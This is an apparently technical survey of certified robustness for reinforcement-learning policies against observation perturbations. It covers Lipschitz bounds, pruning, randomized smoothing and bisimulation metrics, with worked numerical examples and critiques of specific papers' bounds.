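Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, point out that assumptions in total variation distance fail for deterministic environments, and use the Wasserstein distance for the dynamics as well. A deterministic environment then qualifies if nearby states and actions lead to nearby next states. Let L_W be the limit on that rate. Q-values change at a rate of at most

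L_Q = L_r / [1 − gamma·L_W·(1 + L)], provided that gamma·L_W·(1 + L) < 1.

The loss of return is then at most L_Q·L·epsilon/(1 − gamma). Maran and colleagues compare an expert with its imitator, but the argument also covers observation errors if the lemma uses the Q-values of the unattacked policy. The attacked policy's Q-values may jump, because the adversary can switch abruptly from one perturbation to another.

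The condition is hard to meet. If gamma is 0.99 and L is 1, L_W must be below about 0.505, so every step must roughly halve the distance between nearby states. Maran and colleagues call the requirement very demanding and often unrealistic.

Their counterexample has a single action, so the policy cannot react to the state. The state is a number between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by 1.15 up to those limits, and the reward equals the state. With gamma at 0.75, the value function's slope is at most 1/(1 − 0.75 × 1.15), or about 7.27. With gamma at 0.9, a difference between two states grows by 15% per step while discounting reduces its weight by only 10%, so the slope at zero is infinite. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives a similar example in which the state doubles at each step and the slope is already infinite at gamma = 0.5.

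Maran and colleagues prove that a weaker bound still holds, in which the difference in value grows at most as a power of the distance between states. In their example with gamma at 0.9, the exponent can be anything below about 0.75. At 0.75, making the error ten times smaller would reduce the bound by a factor of only 5.6.

### What Lipschitz cloning achieved in tests

*Robust Behavior Cloning* trains policies by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded runs. For each task, the researchers trained an expert with reinforcement learning and recorded 100 of its runs. They compared a plain clone, one trained with Shen and colleagues' smoothness penalty, and one trained with a target for its Lipschitz bound.

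The product of the layers' norms can exceed the target even after training, because training only adds a penalty when it does. A certifier should therefore recompute the product from the final weights. The table gives the average return under the worst of three kinds of perturbation, with the unperturbed return in brackets.

| Task and epsilon | Target bound | Plain clone | Smoothness penalty | Lipschitz clone |
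|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.03 | 50 | 889 (3,340) | 873 (3,182) | 1,094 (3,330) |
| Walker2d, 0.03 | 30 | 1,394 (4,378) | 1,379 (4,418) | 2,268 (4,370) |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5 | 2,348 (5,399) | 2,430 (5,449) | 3,548 (5,313) |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 10 | 186 (483) | 177 (440) | 207 (473) |

The Lipschitz clones did best under attack on every task and lost little of their unperturbed return. On Hopper the improvement was small compared with the standard deviation between episodes, which was about 500. If the Hopper clone met its target, an attack could still move a motor command by up to 1.5 out of a total range of 2.

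All these returns are measured rather than certified. The deterministic theorem does not apply to the three robots, and the randomised one gives no useful bound for CartPole. On the robots, the most damaging perturbations came from a network trained to change the clone's action as much as possible. An adversary trained to minimise the return might do more damage.

### Pruning and the certificate

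Pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, can tighten a return certificate. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* bounds the loss of return by α·c·L̃·epsilon, where α is close to 2·R_max/(1 − gamma)² and c converts changes in the network's output into changes in action probabilities. L̃ is a surrogate for the Lipschitz constant. It multiplies together, for each layer, the smaller of two numbers:

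- the square root of the sum of the squared weights;
- the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, using absolute values.

Setting a weight to zero cannot raise either number, so pruning a fixed network never worsens the certificate. If training continues after pruning, the remaining weights may grow and worsen it.

Pruning can, however, raise the true sensitivity. For example, a layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every input by √2, or 1.41, and its surrogate is 2. Replacing the −1 with zero lowers the surrogate to 1.73, but the layer now stretches some inputs by 1.62. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's broader claim that pruning never makes a policy less robust.

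A certificate can also improve without becoming useful. For a Hopper policy with L̃ = 1, action noise with a standard deviation of 1, gamma = 0.99 and epsilon = 0.075, the formula bounds the loss at about 590·R_max, roughly three times the largest possible loss. L̃ also limits sensitivity in the l2 norm, while the experiments use l-infinity perturbations. With Hopper's 11 sensor readings, a perturbation can be 3.3 times as large in the l2 norm as in the l-infinity norm, and the printed theorem omits this factor.

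The experiments support moderate pruning. The best balance between unattacked and attacked returns came from removing about 30–50% of the weights for Hopper and Walker2d, and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. At those levels, returns under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of an unpruned PPO agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Beyond 50%, Walker2d's robustness collapsed. The paper's bound on the total shortfall allows for this by including a term for the performance lost to pruning.

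### When the system corrects its own errors

The ledge example assumes that one mistake ruins everything afterwards, but many controlled systems recover. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, use this to limit how far observation errors can push a system off course. They study a policy that imitates an expert controller. Let q be the largest factor by which one step under the expert's control multiplies the distance between two states, and let b be the rate at which the next state moves with the action. If the imitator's action differs from the expert's by at most e on true observations, then

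new distance from the expert's path ≤ q·(old distance) + b·(L·epsilon + e).

The first term carries over the existing deviation, and the second adds the effect of the latest wrong action. After t steps, the distance is at most b·(L·epsilon + e)·(1 − q^t)/(1 − q).

Suppose each step adds at most 0.01 to the system's deviation from the expert's path. With q = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1. After 100 steps, it is at most 1 with q = 1 and at most about 1,380 with q = 1.1. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same kind of sum to bound the effect of changed actions, but with the growth rate of the dynamics alone, so its bound doesn't account for feedback that corrects errors.

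Al Makdah and colleagues also bound the extra cost that measurement errors cause. Their bound keeps one factor of 1/(1 − gamma), because errors recur at every step, but replaces the second with a constant that depends on how quickly the system settles. If the system's distance from its target shrinks by 10% per step and gamma is 0.99, that constant is about 5, compared with 100 in the general bound. The printed formula appears to have an extra factor of L, judging by the companion bound for imitation errors. If so, the printed bound is too small when L is below 1, so it is worth deriving again before use.

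These results require more than a Lipschitz bound on the policy. The expert must stabilise the system, the cost must be smooth and strongly convex, and the errors must be small enough to keep the state inside the region the analysis covers. Learning the policy requires only recorded demonstrations, but calculating the guarantee also requires constants that describe the system.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that follows a path. The expert's Lipschitz constant was 0.51. A policy with a bound of 1 copied the expert exactly, while one with a bound of 0.1 could not copy it and followed the path poorly. With measurement errors of up to 0.5, the expert and its exact copy performed worse, but the policy with the bound of 0.1 performed almost as before. A simulated wheeled robot showed the same pattern. They conclude that a policy can perform better without measurement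 errors only by becoming less robust to them.

This conclusion does not hold for every system. Suppose the state x is the distance from a target, and the next state is 1.2·x + u, so without control the distance grows by 20% per step. A controller with Lipschitz constant k applies u = −k·(x + δ), where δ is a measurement error of at most epsilon.

| Lipschitz constant k | Factor q | Largest lasting distance from the target |
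|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3·epsilon |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4·epsilon |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2·epsilon |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 3.4·epsilon |

Lowering k from 1.2 to 0.3 makes each action less sensitive to errors, but the same errors push the system further off target because the weaker controller corrects deviations more slowly, letting them accumulate. The settling constants in the bound on extra cost also depend on the controller, so lowering L without updating them leaves this effect out of the bound.

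The example also yields a useful return certificate. Suppose the reward is 1 − |x|, k = 0.7, epsilon = 0.01 and the state starts at the target. The state then never moves more than 0.014 from the target, so at gamma = 0.99 the policy loses at most 1.4 of a maximum return of 100.

### Why no policy may be best from every state

A bound on lost return only compares a policy's return under attack with its return without an attack. Policies could instead be compared by their return under the worst attack, but Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which no policy has the highest such return from every state.

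In that example, the agent is rewarded for action 2 in state 1 and for action 1 in states 2 and 3. The proof also depends on the transitions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it to the next state in a cycle. The table gives each policy's value under the worst adversary, at gamma = 0.99. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same rules.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
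|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action with probability 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 1 with probability 90% | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, since always taking action 1 does. It must therefore always choose action 1 when it observes either of them. It must also always choose action 1 when it observes state 1, because otherwise the adversary could show it state 1 while it was really in state 2 or 3, and its value there would fall below 100. But then it earns nothing from state 1, because it never leaves, whereas the random policies earn something.

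The example also shows that randomising can help, since no deterministic policy matches the 50% policy from all three states. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that games with several agents may also lack a policy that is best from every state.

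A designer can avoid the problem by fixing how often each starting state occurs and maximising the average worst-case return. If the three states are equally likely, always taking action 1 averages 66.7 and the 90% policy 63.3, but if every run starts in state 1, the 90% policy is far better. A claim that a policy is optimal under attack therefore needs to include how often runs begin in each state.

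Such conflicts can matter even if they are confined to a small share of the possible states, because an agent may spend much of a run there. Li and colleagues, who developed CAR-DQN, dismiss them because they affect so few states. In CartPole, however, the agent can push only left or right, and a good agent keeps the pole almost upright, so it spends most of its time near the states where the better push changes from one side to the other.

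## Certifying the return by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a network's input and averages the output, also gives a Lipschitz bound without changing the network. It works for any policy and can produce useful bounds on the return, whereas general bounds for Lipschitz policies usually aren't useful.

### Why averaging limits the slope

Suppose a network's Q-values always lie between V_min and V_max, and let V be the width of this range. The smoothed Q-value at s is the average

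Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + Δ, a)],

where Δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input. Moving s slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy observations. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so their averages are close, however jagged Q itself is.

The slope of Q̃ in any direction follows from differentiating the Gaussian density. It equals E[Q(s + Δ, a)·z]/σ², where z is the component of the noise in that direction. Since z averages zero, subtracting V_min from Q changes nothing, so Q can be treated as lying between 0 and V. The slope is then largest if Q equals V wherever z is positive and 0 elsewhere. The positive part of z averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so

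slope of Q̃ ≤ 0.4·V/σ.

CROP, by Wu and colleagues, bounds the slope by 0.8·V/σ. This bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because the proof uses the absolute value of z. With V = 1, the tighter bound of 0.4·V/σ limits the slope to 4 for noise of σ = 0.1 and to 2 for σ = 0.2.

### Certifying one action

In the earlier Pong frame, "up" scored 0.80 and "stay" 0.74. If these are smoothed scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.1, each score changes by at most 4 per unit of l2 distance, so the gap between them changes by at most 8. "Up" therefore still scores higher under any perturbation with an l2 length below 0.06/8 = 0.0075.

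Wu and colleagues prove a better radius,

r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where q₁ and q₂ are the two best smoothed scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This improves on the first calculation because a smoothed score can reach the maximum slope only when it is 0.5. Here it gives 0.0099, equivalent to changing one pixel by two and a half grey levels. More noise increases the factor σ but usually brings the scores closer together, so the best σ depends on the game.

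A computer can only estimate the averages. With m samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of V·√(ln(1/α)/(2m)), where α is the accepted chance of error for each score. At α = 0.05, the margin is 12% of the range for 100 samples and 1.2% for 10,000. The Pong action has no certificate with 100 samples because the margin exceeds the gap between the scores. With 10,000 samples, its radius is 0.0059.

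A wider range also gives a smaller radius. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give an example with smoothed scores of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 samples. The radius is 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5, but 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. CROP estimates the range from sampled runs, and they object that this may overstate the radius. But CROP also clips the network's outputs to the estimated range, so its certificate is sound for an agent that uses the clipped outputs.

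Sun and colleagues avoid using the range by taking one vote for an action from each noisy copy of the observation. The vote shares, which lie between 0 and 1, replace q₁ and q₂ in the formula. A unanimous vote certifies the largest radius, which is only 1.16σ with 100 samples and 2.25σ with 10,000, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles it.

Such a certificate has two limits for a running agent. The 5% chance of error applies to each estimate, so a claim about a whole run needs a much smaller α. The certificate also describes the exact average, but the agent acts on a fresh sample of noise. Near the certified radius, the two actions may be almost tied, so the agent may pick the wrong one by chance.

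### Certifying a whole episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies the return directly. The agent adds noise once to each new observation and acts on the result. The adversary has an l2 budget B for the whole episode and can use most of it on the frames that matter, such as those where the ball approaches the paddle. It can alter each frame only when the frame first appears, not later in the agent's memory.

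If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when there is no attack, then under any attack within the budget it reaches that score with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

A 95% chance of winning can therefore fall no lower than 74% when B = σ, or 36% when B = 2σ.

For perturbations fixed in advance, this formula follows from the proof for image classifiers, because the noisy observations of the episode form one long Gaussian vector and the attack shifts it by at most B. The proof does not apply to an adversary that reacts to the agent's movements. Suppose the noise in the first frame affects whether the paddle moves up or down. The adversary can then perturb the second frame in one direction after "up" and in the opposite direction after "down", so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted copy of the original Gaussian.

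Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in three steps:

1. They show that randomness does not help the adversary, since for any random strategy some deterministic one does at least as much damage.
2. They consider the last two perturbations, with everything earlier held fixed. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates good outcomes from bad ones, and the damage depends on the combined length of the perturbations but not on their direction. The adversary could therefore have spent the same budget in the earlier of the two steps. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to a single input in the first observation.
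3. The remaining adversary only shifts a Gaussian by B, so the classifier formula applies.

No attack in any game does more damage than using the whole perturbation budget on the first frame does in the worst possible game. In a real game, a different attack may do more damage than this one. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the bound is exact, so a better bound needs assumptions about the environment.

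The result gives a much tighter bound than adding up the possible damage at each step. Suppose an attack with epsilon = 0.025σ can change the action probabilities by 0.01 in total variation distance at every step. Over 100 steps these changes add up to 1, so a step-by-step bound cannot rule out a total loss. In the smoothing theorem, B = 0.25σ, which limits the total variation distance between whole runs to about 0.1. The theorem also rules out the ledge example, in which an attack raised the chance of a wrong step from zero to 1%. With Gaussian noise, an attack cannot cause an error that had zero probability without it, and it raises a 1% chance of error only to 1.07%.

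Kumar and colleagues computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes, at a confidence level of 95%. The tasks were CartPole, Mountain Car (which has continuous actions), a one-point version of Pong that lasts about 100 steps, and 250 steps of the road-crossing game Freeway. In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's certified average return was higher than an undefended agent's average return under an actual attack.

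The method failed on a full 21-point game of Pong. The proof allows one perturbation to affect every later reward, but in Pong each point depends only loosely on the one before. To lower the score throughout the game, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points. Certifying against that budget requires more noise in every frame, but the agent's tolerance for noise does not increase with the length of the game.

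### Return certificates in CROP

Wu and colleagues offer two kinds of return certificate. The first, global smoothing, also adds noise to every observation in a run. An adversary that can perturb the observation at each of H steps by up to epsilon has a total budget of at most epsilon·√H. Their proof assumes the perturbations are fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for adversaries that adapt.

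Global smoothing can bound either the average return or a percentile. In a Pong run of 2,500 steps with σ = 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.001, the total budget is 0.05. CROP's bound on the average then allows a loss of 16.8 points out of a range of 42. The percentile bound guarantees that the median score under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the scores without an attack. If the agent wins nearly every noisy run by a wide margin, that percentile is still a high score.

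The second kind of certificate, local smoothing, uses the averaged Q-values to choose each action and then searches the trajectories an attack could cause. At each state, the radius formula gives the actions that an attack of size epsilon could cause. The algorithm follows each of these actions to a new state, repeats the calculation there and records the lowest return it finds. It then raises epsilon to the next value at which another action becomes possible. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the number of states to explore can grow exponentially.

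Wu and colleagues applied these methods to agents trained with nine different methods. Radial agents had the best certificates on Freeway, and agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' convex relaxation had the best on Pong. Freeway agents tolerated noise with σ up to 1.0, but Pong agents generally needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The local search found non-trivial bounds on Pong only for small perturbations. On Freeway, several of its bounds equalled the agent's score under a PGD attack, so neither the bound nor the attack could be improved in those cases.

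### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on risk-sensitive certificates, instead bound the exponential utility

(1/β)·log E[exp(β·return)].

For small β, the utility is close to the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises variation. If a policy's return is 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest, its mean return is 0.9, but its utility at β = −0.7 is 0.86.

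The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which also covers adversaries that replace a limited number of actions. Li and colleagues start from the distribution of runs without an attack and consider every distribution within a certain statistical distance of it. This set includes every distribution an attacker could cause, and some that no attacker could, so the lowest utility in the set is a lower bound on the utility under attack. A duality argument reduces the search over distributions to a search over two numbers. Sampled runs then give the bound with 99% confidence.

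To calculate the distance, they assume the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The reduction by Kumar and colleagues justifies this assumption for a total l2 budget. It also covers an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, because the l2 norm never exceeds the l1 norm.

The experiments used lunar landing with σ = 0.05, CartPole with σ = 0.2 and a machine-maintenance problem with σ = 0.5. Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and certified each at several levels of risk aversion, including none. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even for the plain average return. In lunar landing, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The bounds rose and fell similarly in the other two tasks.

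The maintenance problem suggests why. The machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2 until wear reaches 9, when it becomes compulsory and costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine when wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy sets that threshold lower. If an error makes a badly worn machine look less worn, the reading may still be above the lower threshold. With too much risk aversion, however, the policy spends so much on unnecessary repairs that the certified bound falls.

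Li and colleagues report the largest gains at large perturbation budgets, and these results need checking. In lunar landing, the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. Even at 4σ, an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 runs without an attack could occur in 61% of attacked runs, so a valid bound must depend mostly on outcomes that sampling is unlikely to find. Because Gaussian noise can produce any observation, and so almost any sequence of actions, valid bounds at very large budgets should be close to the worst possible result for nearly every policy. The printed algorithm also applies the exponential at every step, although the formula requires it only once, at the end of the run.

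### What the noise costs

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier smoothed agents play too badly to be useful. They tested agents, including their own S-DQN, on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The table gives average scores, scaled so that an ordinary DQN scores 1 when it isn't attacked. The attacks use PGD in the l-infinity norm.

| Agent | No attack | Attack, 0.01 | Attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
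| Plain DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain DQN, smoothed | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain DQN with S-DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.377 |
| Radial | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.210 |
| Radial, smoothed | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.240 |
| Radial with S-DQN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.735 |

In Pong, smoothing alone turned agents that won every point into agents that lost almost every point.

The criticism is partly about how these agents were set up. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in Pong, at least three times the level that Wu and colleagues found suitable. They also describe earlier smoothing as applied only after training, but Kumar and colleagues added noise during training too. The comparison includes no agents trained this way. Training with noise is not always enough, though. In CROP's tests on Freeway, an agent trained on noisy frames gained hardly any certified robustness as σ increased.

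S-DQN makes noisy copies of each frame, passes them through a denoiser and then a trained DQN, and takes the most common action. The denoiser is a network trained to reconstruct the clean frame and preserve the Q-values. Sun and colleagues also built a stronger attack that accounts for the noise. On RoadRunner, ordinary PGD of size 0.05 reduced the score of S-DQN built on a plain DQN from 47,480 to 17,740, while the new attack reduced it to 0. Earlier tests that used ordinary PGD may therefore have overstated the robustness of smoothed agents.

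The certified perturbations are far smaller than the ones used in the attacks. In Pong, Radial with S-DQN had a certified l2 radius of 0.104 per action. An l-infinity attack of 0.05 on a single 84 by 84 frame can have an l2 length of 4.2, about 40 times as large. The same agent had a certified score of 20 for an l2 perturbation of 0.001 per frame and 18 for 0.005. A perturbation of 0.005 is equivalent to changing one pixel by little more than one grey level.

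Some of the RoadRunner return certificates are not valid at the stated confidence. With σ = 0.05, 2,500 steps and an epsilon of 0.005, the total perturbation budget is 5σ. Certifying the median return then requires bounding the score that only about three in ten million noisy runs fall below. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs, which is too few to bound any percentile below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Their figure of 14,001 for Radial with S-DQN is therefore an estimate based on the worst sampled runs. CROP's procedure would return no bound here.

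A built-in Lipschitz bound restricts the network's architecture. Smoothing avoids this restriction but requires sampling and added noise. The built-in bound holds with certainty, and a single evaluation of the network gives the margin. CROP used 10,000 evaluations for each certified action, but an agent using Policy Smoothing needs only one per step once its return has been certified.

The smoothing guarantee also applies only to the noisy policy. If an engineer turns off the noise to recover the lost score, the original network may be as fragile as before. The agent must add the noise after the attacker has acted, and the attacker must not be able to predict it. Otherwise the attacker could choose a perturbation to suit each noise sample, a case the proof does not cover.

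## What a bisimulation metric measures and what it guarantees

A bisimulation metric compares two states by the rewards they give and the futures they lead to, whereas Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing measure an observation error by how much it changes the input.

### Which states count as the same

A bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Two states may share a group only if, for every action,

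- both give the same reward, and
- both lead to each group with the same probability.

In the version of Pong with a film of a crowd behind the court, all states with the same ball and paddles could form one group, because the crowd affects neither condition.

More than one grouping can satisfy the definition. For example, putting every state in its own group always does. Two states are bisimilar if at least one valid grouping puts them together, and the largest relation contains all such pairs.

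The bisimulation relation is too sensitive to small numerical differences for most uses. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, show this with four states and a single action. In a numerical version of their example, state v gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and states u, s and t give no reward. The agent moves to v with probability 0.50 from s and 0.51 from t, and otherwise moves to u.

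With gamma at 0.9, the values are 10 for v, 0.9 × 0.50 × 10 = 4.50 for s, and 4.59 for t. For most purposes s and t are the same, but they are not bisimilar, because their probabilities of reaching v differ (0.50 and 0.51). Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so a learned model of an environment may have no bisimilar states.

### Turning the relation into a distance

The bisimulation metric replaces the two yes-or-no conditions with amounts:

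d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + gamma·W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, with d itself as the distance between states. Moving probability p from state x to state y adds p·d(x, y) to a transport plan's total, and W is the smallest total of any plan that turns one distribution into the other.

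Using W instead of the total variation distance allows for deterministic environments, as it does in the bound of Maran and colleagues. If s and t lead with certainty to x and y, W is d(x, y).

The definition is circular, because W depends on d. An iterative algorithm solves it by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round gives the largest difference in immediate reward, and each later round accounts for one more future step. If all the distances change by at most x, every value of W changes by at most x, so the next round's distances change by at most gamma·x. The distances therefore converge to a single solution, the fixed point. With rewards between 0 and 1, getting within 0.1 of the fixed point takes 44 rounds at gamma = 0.9 and 688 at gamma = 0.99.

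The four-state example is small enough to solve by hand. States u and v differ in reward by 1 and both stay where they are, so d(u, v) = 1 + 0.9·d(u, v), which gives 10. States s and t pay the same reward. To turn the next-state distribution of s into that of t, the cheapest plan moves a probability of 0.01 from u to v, at a cost of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The distance is therefore

d(s, t) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09,

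which is exactly the difference between their values.

Papers scale the metric differently. Ferns and colleagues weight the reward difference by c_R and the transport cost by c_T. They suggest c_R = 1 − gamma and c_T = gamma, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1 if rewards are in that range too. On that scale, d(s, t) is 0.009. Readers need to know the weights to interpret a reported distance, because at gamma = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 on the normalised scale allows a difference in value of 1. The formulas below use a reward weight of 1.

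### Two guarantees about value

The optimal value changes by at most the metric distance:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

where V* is the value under the best policy. With general weights, the left side is multiplied by c_R, and Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, give the condition that c_T must be at least gamma.

The proof is by induction on the rounds of value iteration, which starts with all values at zero and looks one step further ahead in each round. Suppose that after some round, the values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them. In the next round, the Q-values of action a in s and t differ by at most the difference in reward plus gamma times the difference in average next value. The optimal transport plan pairs up the next states, and the values in each pair differ by at most the distance between the two states,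 so the averages differ by at most W. The Q-values therefore differ by at most d(s, t). Since this holds for every action, the maximum Q-values in s and t also differ by at most d(s, t). These are the new state values, so the argument repeats for the next round.

The proof also shows that |Q*(s, a) − Q*(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t) for each action, a stronger result that Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, state as a lemma. Together the two inequalities limit the cost of using one state's best action in another. If a is the best action in s, then V*(s) = Q*(s, a), and the cost of using it in t is

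V*(t) − Q*(t, a) = [V*(t) − V*(s)] + [Q*(s, a) − Q*(t, a)] ≤ 2·d(s, t).

This covers a single borrowed action followed by the best policy. If the agent borrows an action at every step, and the two states are never more than D apart, the performance difference lemma limits the total loss to 2D/(1 − gamma). With gamma at 0.99 and D at 0.01, the limit is 2 out of a maximum return of 100.

An observation error can have this effect by making one real state look like another. If an adversary can only swap states that are at most D apart, the best policy loses at most 2D/(1 − gamma). An adversary that can only change the crowd in Pong has D = 0, so the best policy loses nothing. The guarantee does not cover a frame that matches no real state, because the metric is defined only between real states. Both inequalities apply to the best policy, so a trained policy needs a separate proof.

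The value guarantee resembles a Lipschitz bound with a constant of 1, and it needs no assumption that the environment is smooth. But two states that are very close physically can be much further apart in the metric. In the one-action example of Maran and colleagues, where the state grows by 15% per step, both the value function and the metric have an infinite slope at zero when gamma is 0.9.

Kemertas and Jepson explain a related bound for methods that merge similar states into groups. If no two states in a group are more than D apart, planning with the groups instead of the individual states gives values that are wrong by at most D/(1 − gamma). At gamma = 0.99, D must be at most 0.1 for this bound to guarantee an error of at most 10 on a value scale of 100.

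### The best action can still flip

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 in state s, and 0.99 and 1.00 in state t. Both actions lead to the same next state from either s or t. The transport cost is then zero and the metric distance is only 0.01, but the best action is the first in s and the second in t.

The guarantees hold here, since the two states have the same value and the first action in t falls 0.01 short of the best action, within the limit of 0.02. The shortfall can also equal the limit. Suppose both actions give a reward of 0.50 in s, while in t the first gives 0.49 and the second gives 0.51. The distance is again 0.01, and the first action, which is one of the best in s, falls 0.02 short of the best action in t.

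Replacing 0.99 with 0.999999 brings the two states closer together, but their best actions still differ. No positive distance is small enough to guarantee that two states have the same best action. A bisimulation metric can therefore support a claim about return but not, by itself, a claim that the action stays the same.

This problem occurs somewhere in any task with continuous states and a finite set of actions. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the state space in such a task is connected (roughly, all in one piece), a continuous deterministic policy must choose the same action everywhere. A deterministic policy that uses more than one action must therefore choose different actions in some states that are arbitrarily close together.

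The best action at s is also the best at t if its margin at s is more than 2·d(s, t), because each Q-value changes by at most d(s, t) between the two states. This is the margin rule for l-infinity perturbations, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and d(s, t) in place of epsilon. In the flip example, the margin is 0.01, but it would have to be more than 0.02 to guarantee that the best action stays the same.

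Whether a flip in the chosen action matters depends on the claim being certified. A car heading straight for a post can pass it on either side, and a tiny sideways shift may change which side is better. Far from the post, choosing the other side barely changes the return. Close to the post, the same steering command may take the car safely past from one position and into the post from another, so the metric distance between these positions is large. A return certificate can allow flips far from the post, but it requires proof that D stays small at every step.

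### The metric for a fixed policy

The maximum over actions makes the metric pessimistic. Two states are far apart if any action separates them, even one that no sensible agent would take. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, therefore defines a version for a fixed policy π:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + gamma·W(P_π(s), P_π(t)).

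R_π and P_π are the average reward and the next-state distribution when the agent follows π. Without the maximum, the metric is easier to estimate from recorded runs and works with continuous actions. Castro proves that |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t).

The second guarantee does not carry over to the fixed-policy distance. Suppose that "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0 in state s, that these rewards are swapped in state t, and that neither action changes the state. With gamma at 0.9, the ordinary distance between s and t is 10. The best policy receives a reward of 1 per step in both states, so the fixed-policy distance is 0. But an agent that always takes the best action for s while in t gets a return of 0, when the best possible return is 10.

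Castro argues that the ordinary metric is too pessimistic because it assigns a large distance to a similar pair of states, which have equal values but different best actions. This criticism is fair if the aim is to predict values, but the large distance is useful for certification because it separates states that need different actions.

The same example contradicts part of the lemma by Le Lan and colleagues, which states that a policy's Q-values also differ between two states by at most the fixed-policy distance. The distance between s and t is 0, but "left" has a Q-value of 10 in s and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in t. The lemma's inequality for V^π is correct, but any proof that relies on its inequality for Q^π is unsound.

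The lax bisimulation metric of Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) has the same weakness for this purpose. It allows "left" in one state to match "right" in another, which gives a tighter bound on the difference in optimal value. The distance in the example is again 0, and Le Lan and colleagues show that the optimal Q-values need not be continuous in this metric.

### A metric that does bound actions

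Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the actions directly. Their policy similarity metric replaces the difference in reward with a difference between the best policy's actions:

d*(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + gamma·W(P_π*(x), P_π*(y)).

For discrete actions, DIST is the total variation distance between the action probabilities. For continuous actions, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the mean actions. The second term compares the best actions at later steps, using d* as the transport cost.

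Since the second term is never negative, the best actions in two states differ by at most d*. If the best policy is deterministic and the actions are discrete, DIST is either 0 or 1, so two states less than 1 apart have the same best action. The states in the flip example are exactly 1 apart.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a bound for whole runs. An agent in an unfamiliar state y finds the closest familiar state x and takes the best action for x, then does the same at the next step. The expected total variation distance between its actions and the best ones, summed over the run with discounting, is at most

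(1 + gamma)/(1 − gamma) · d*(x, y).

This constant is nearly twice as large as necessary when gamma is close to 1, because the proof counts each shift of probability twice. Counting it once gives d*(x, y)/(1 − gamma). If, in a deterministic environment, the best actions from x and y first differ after t steps and agree again afterwards, the distance is gamma^t. The sharper bound is then large enough to cover an agent that chooses wrongly at every step from that point on.

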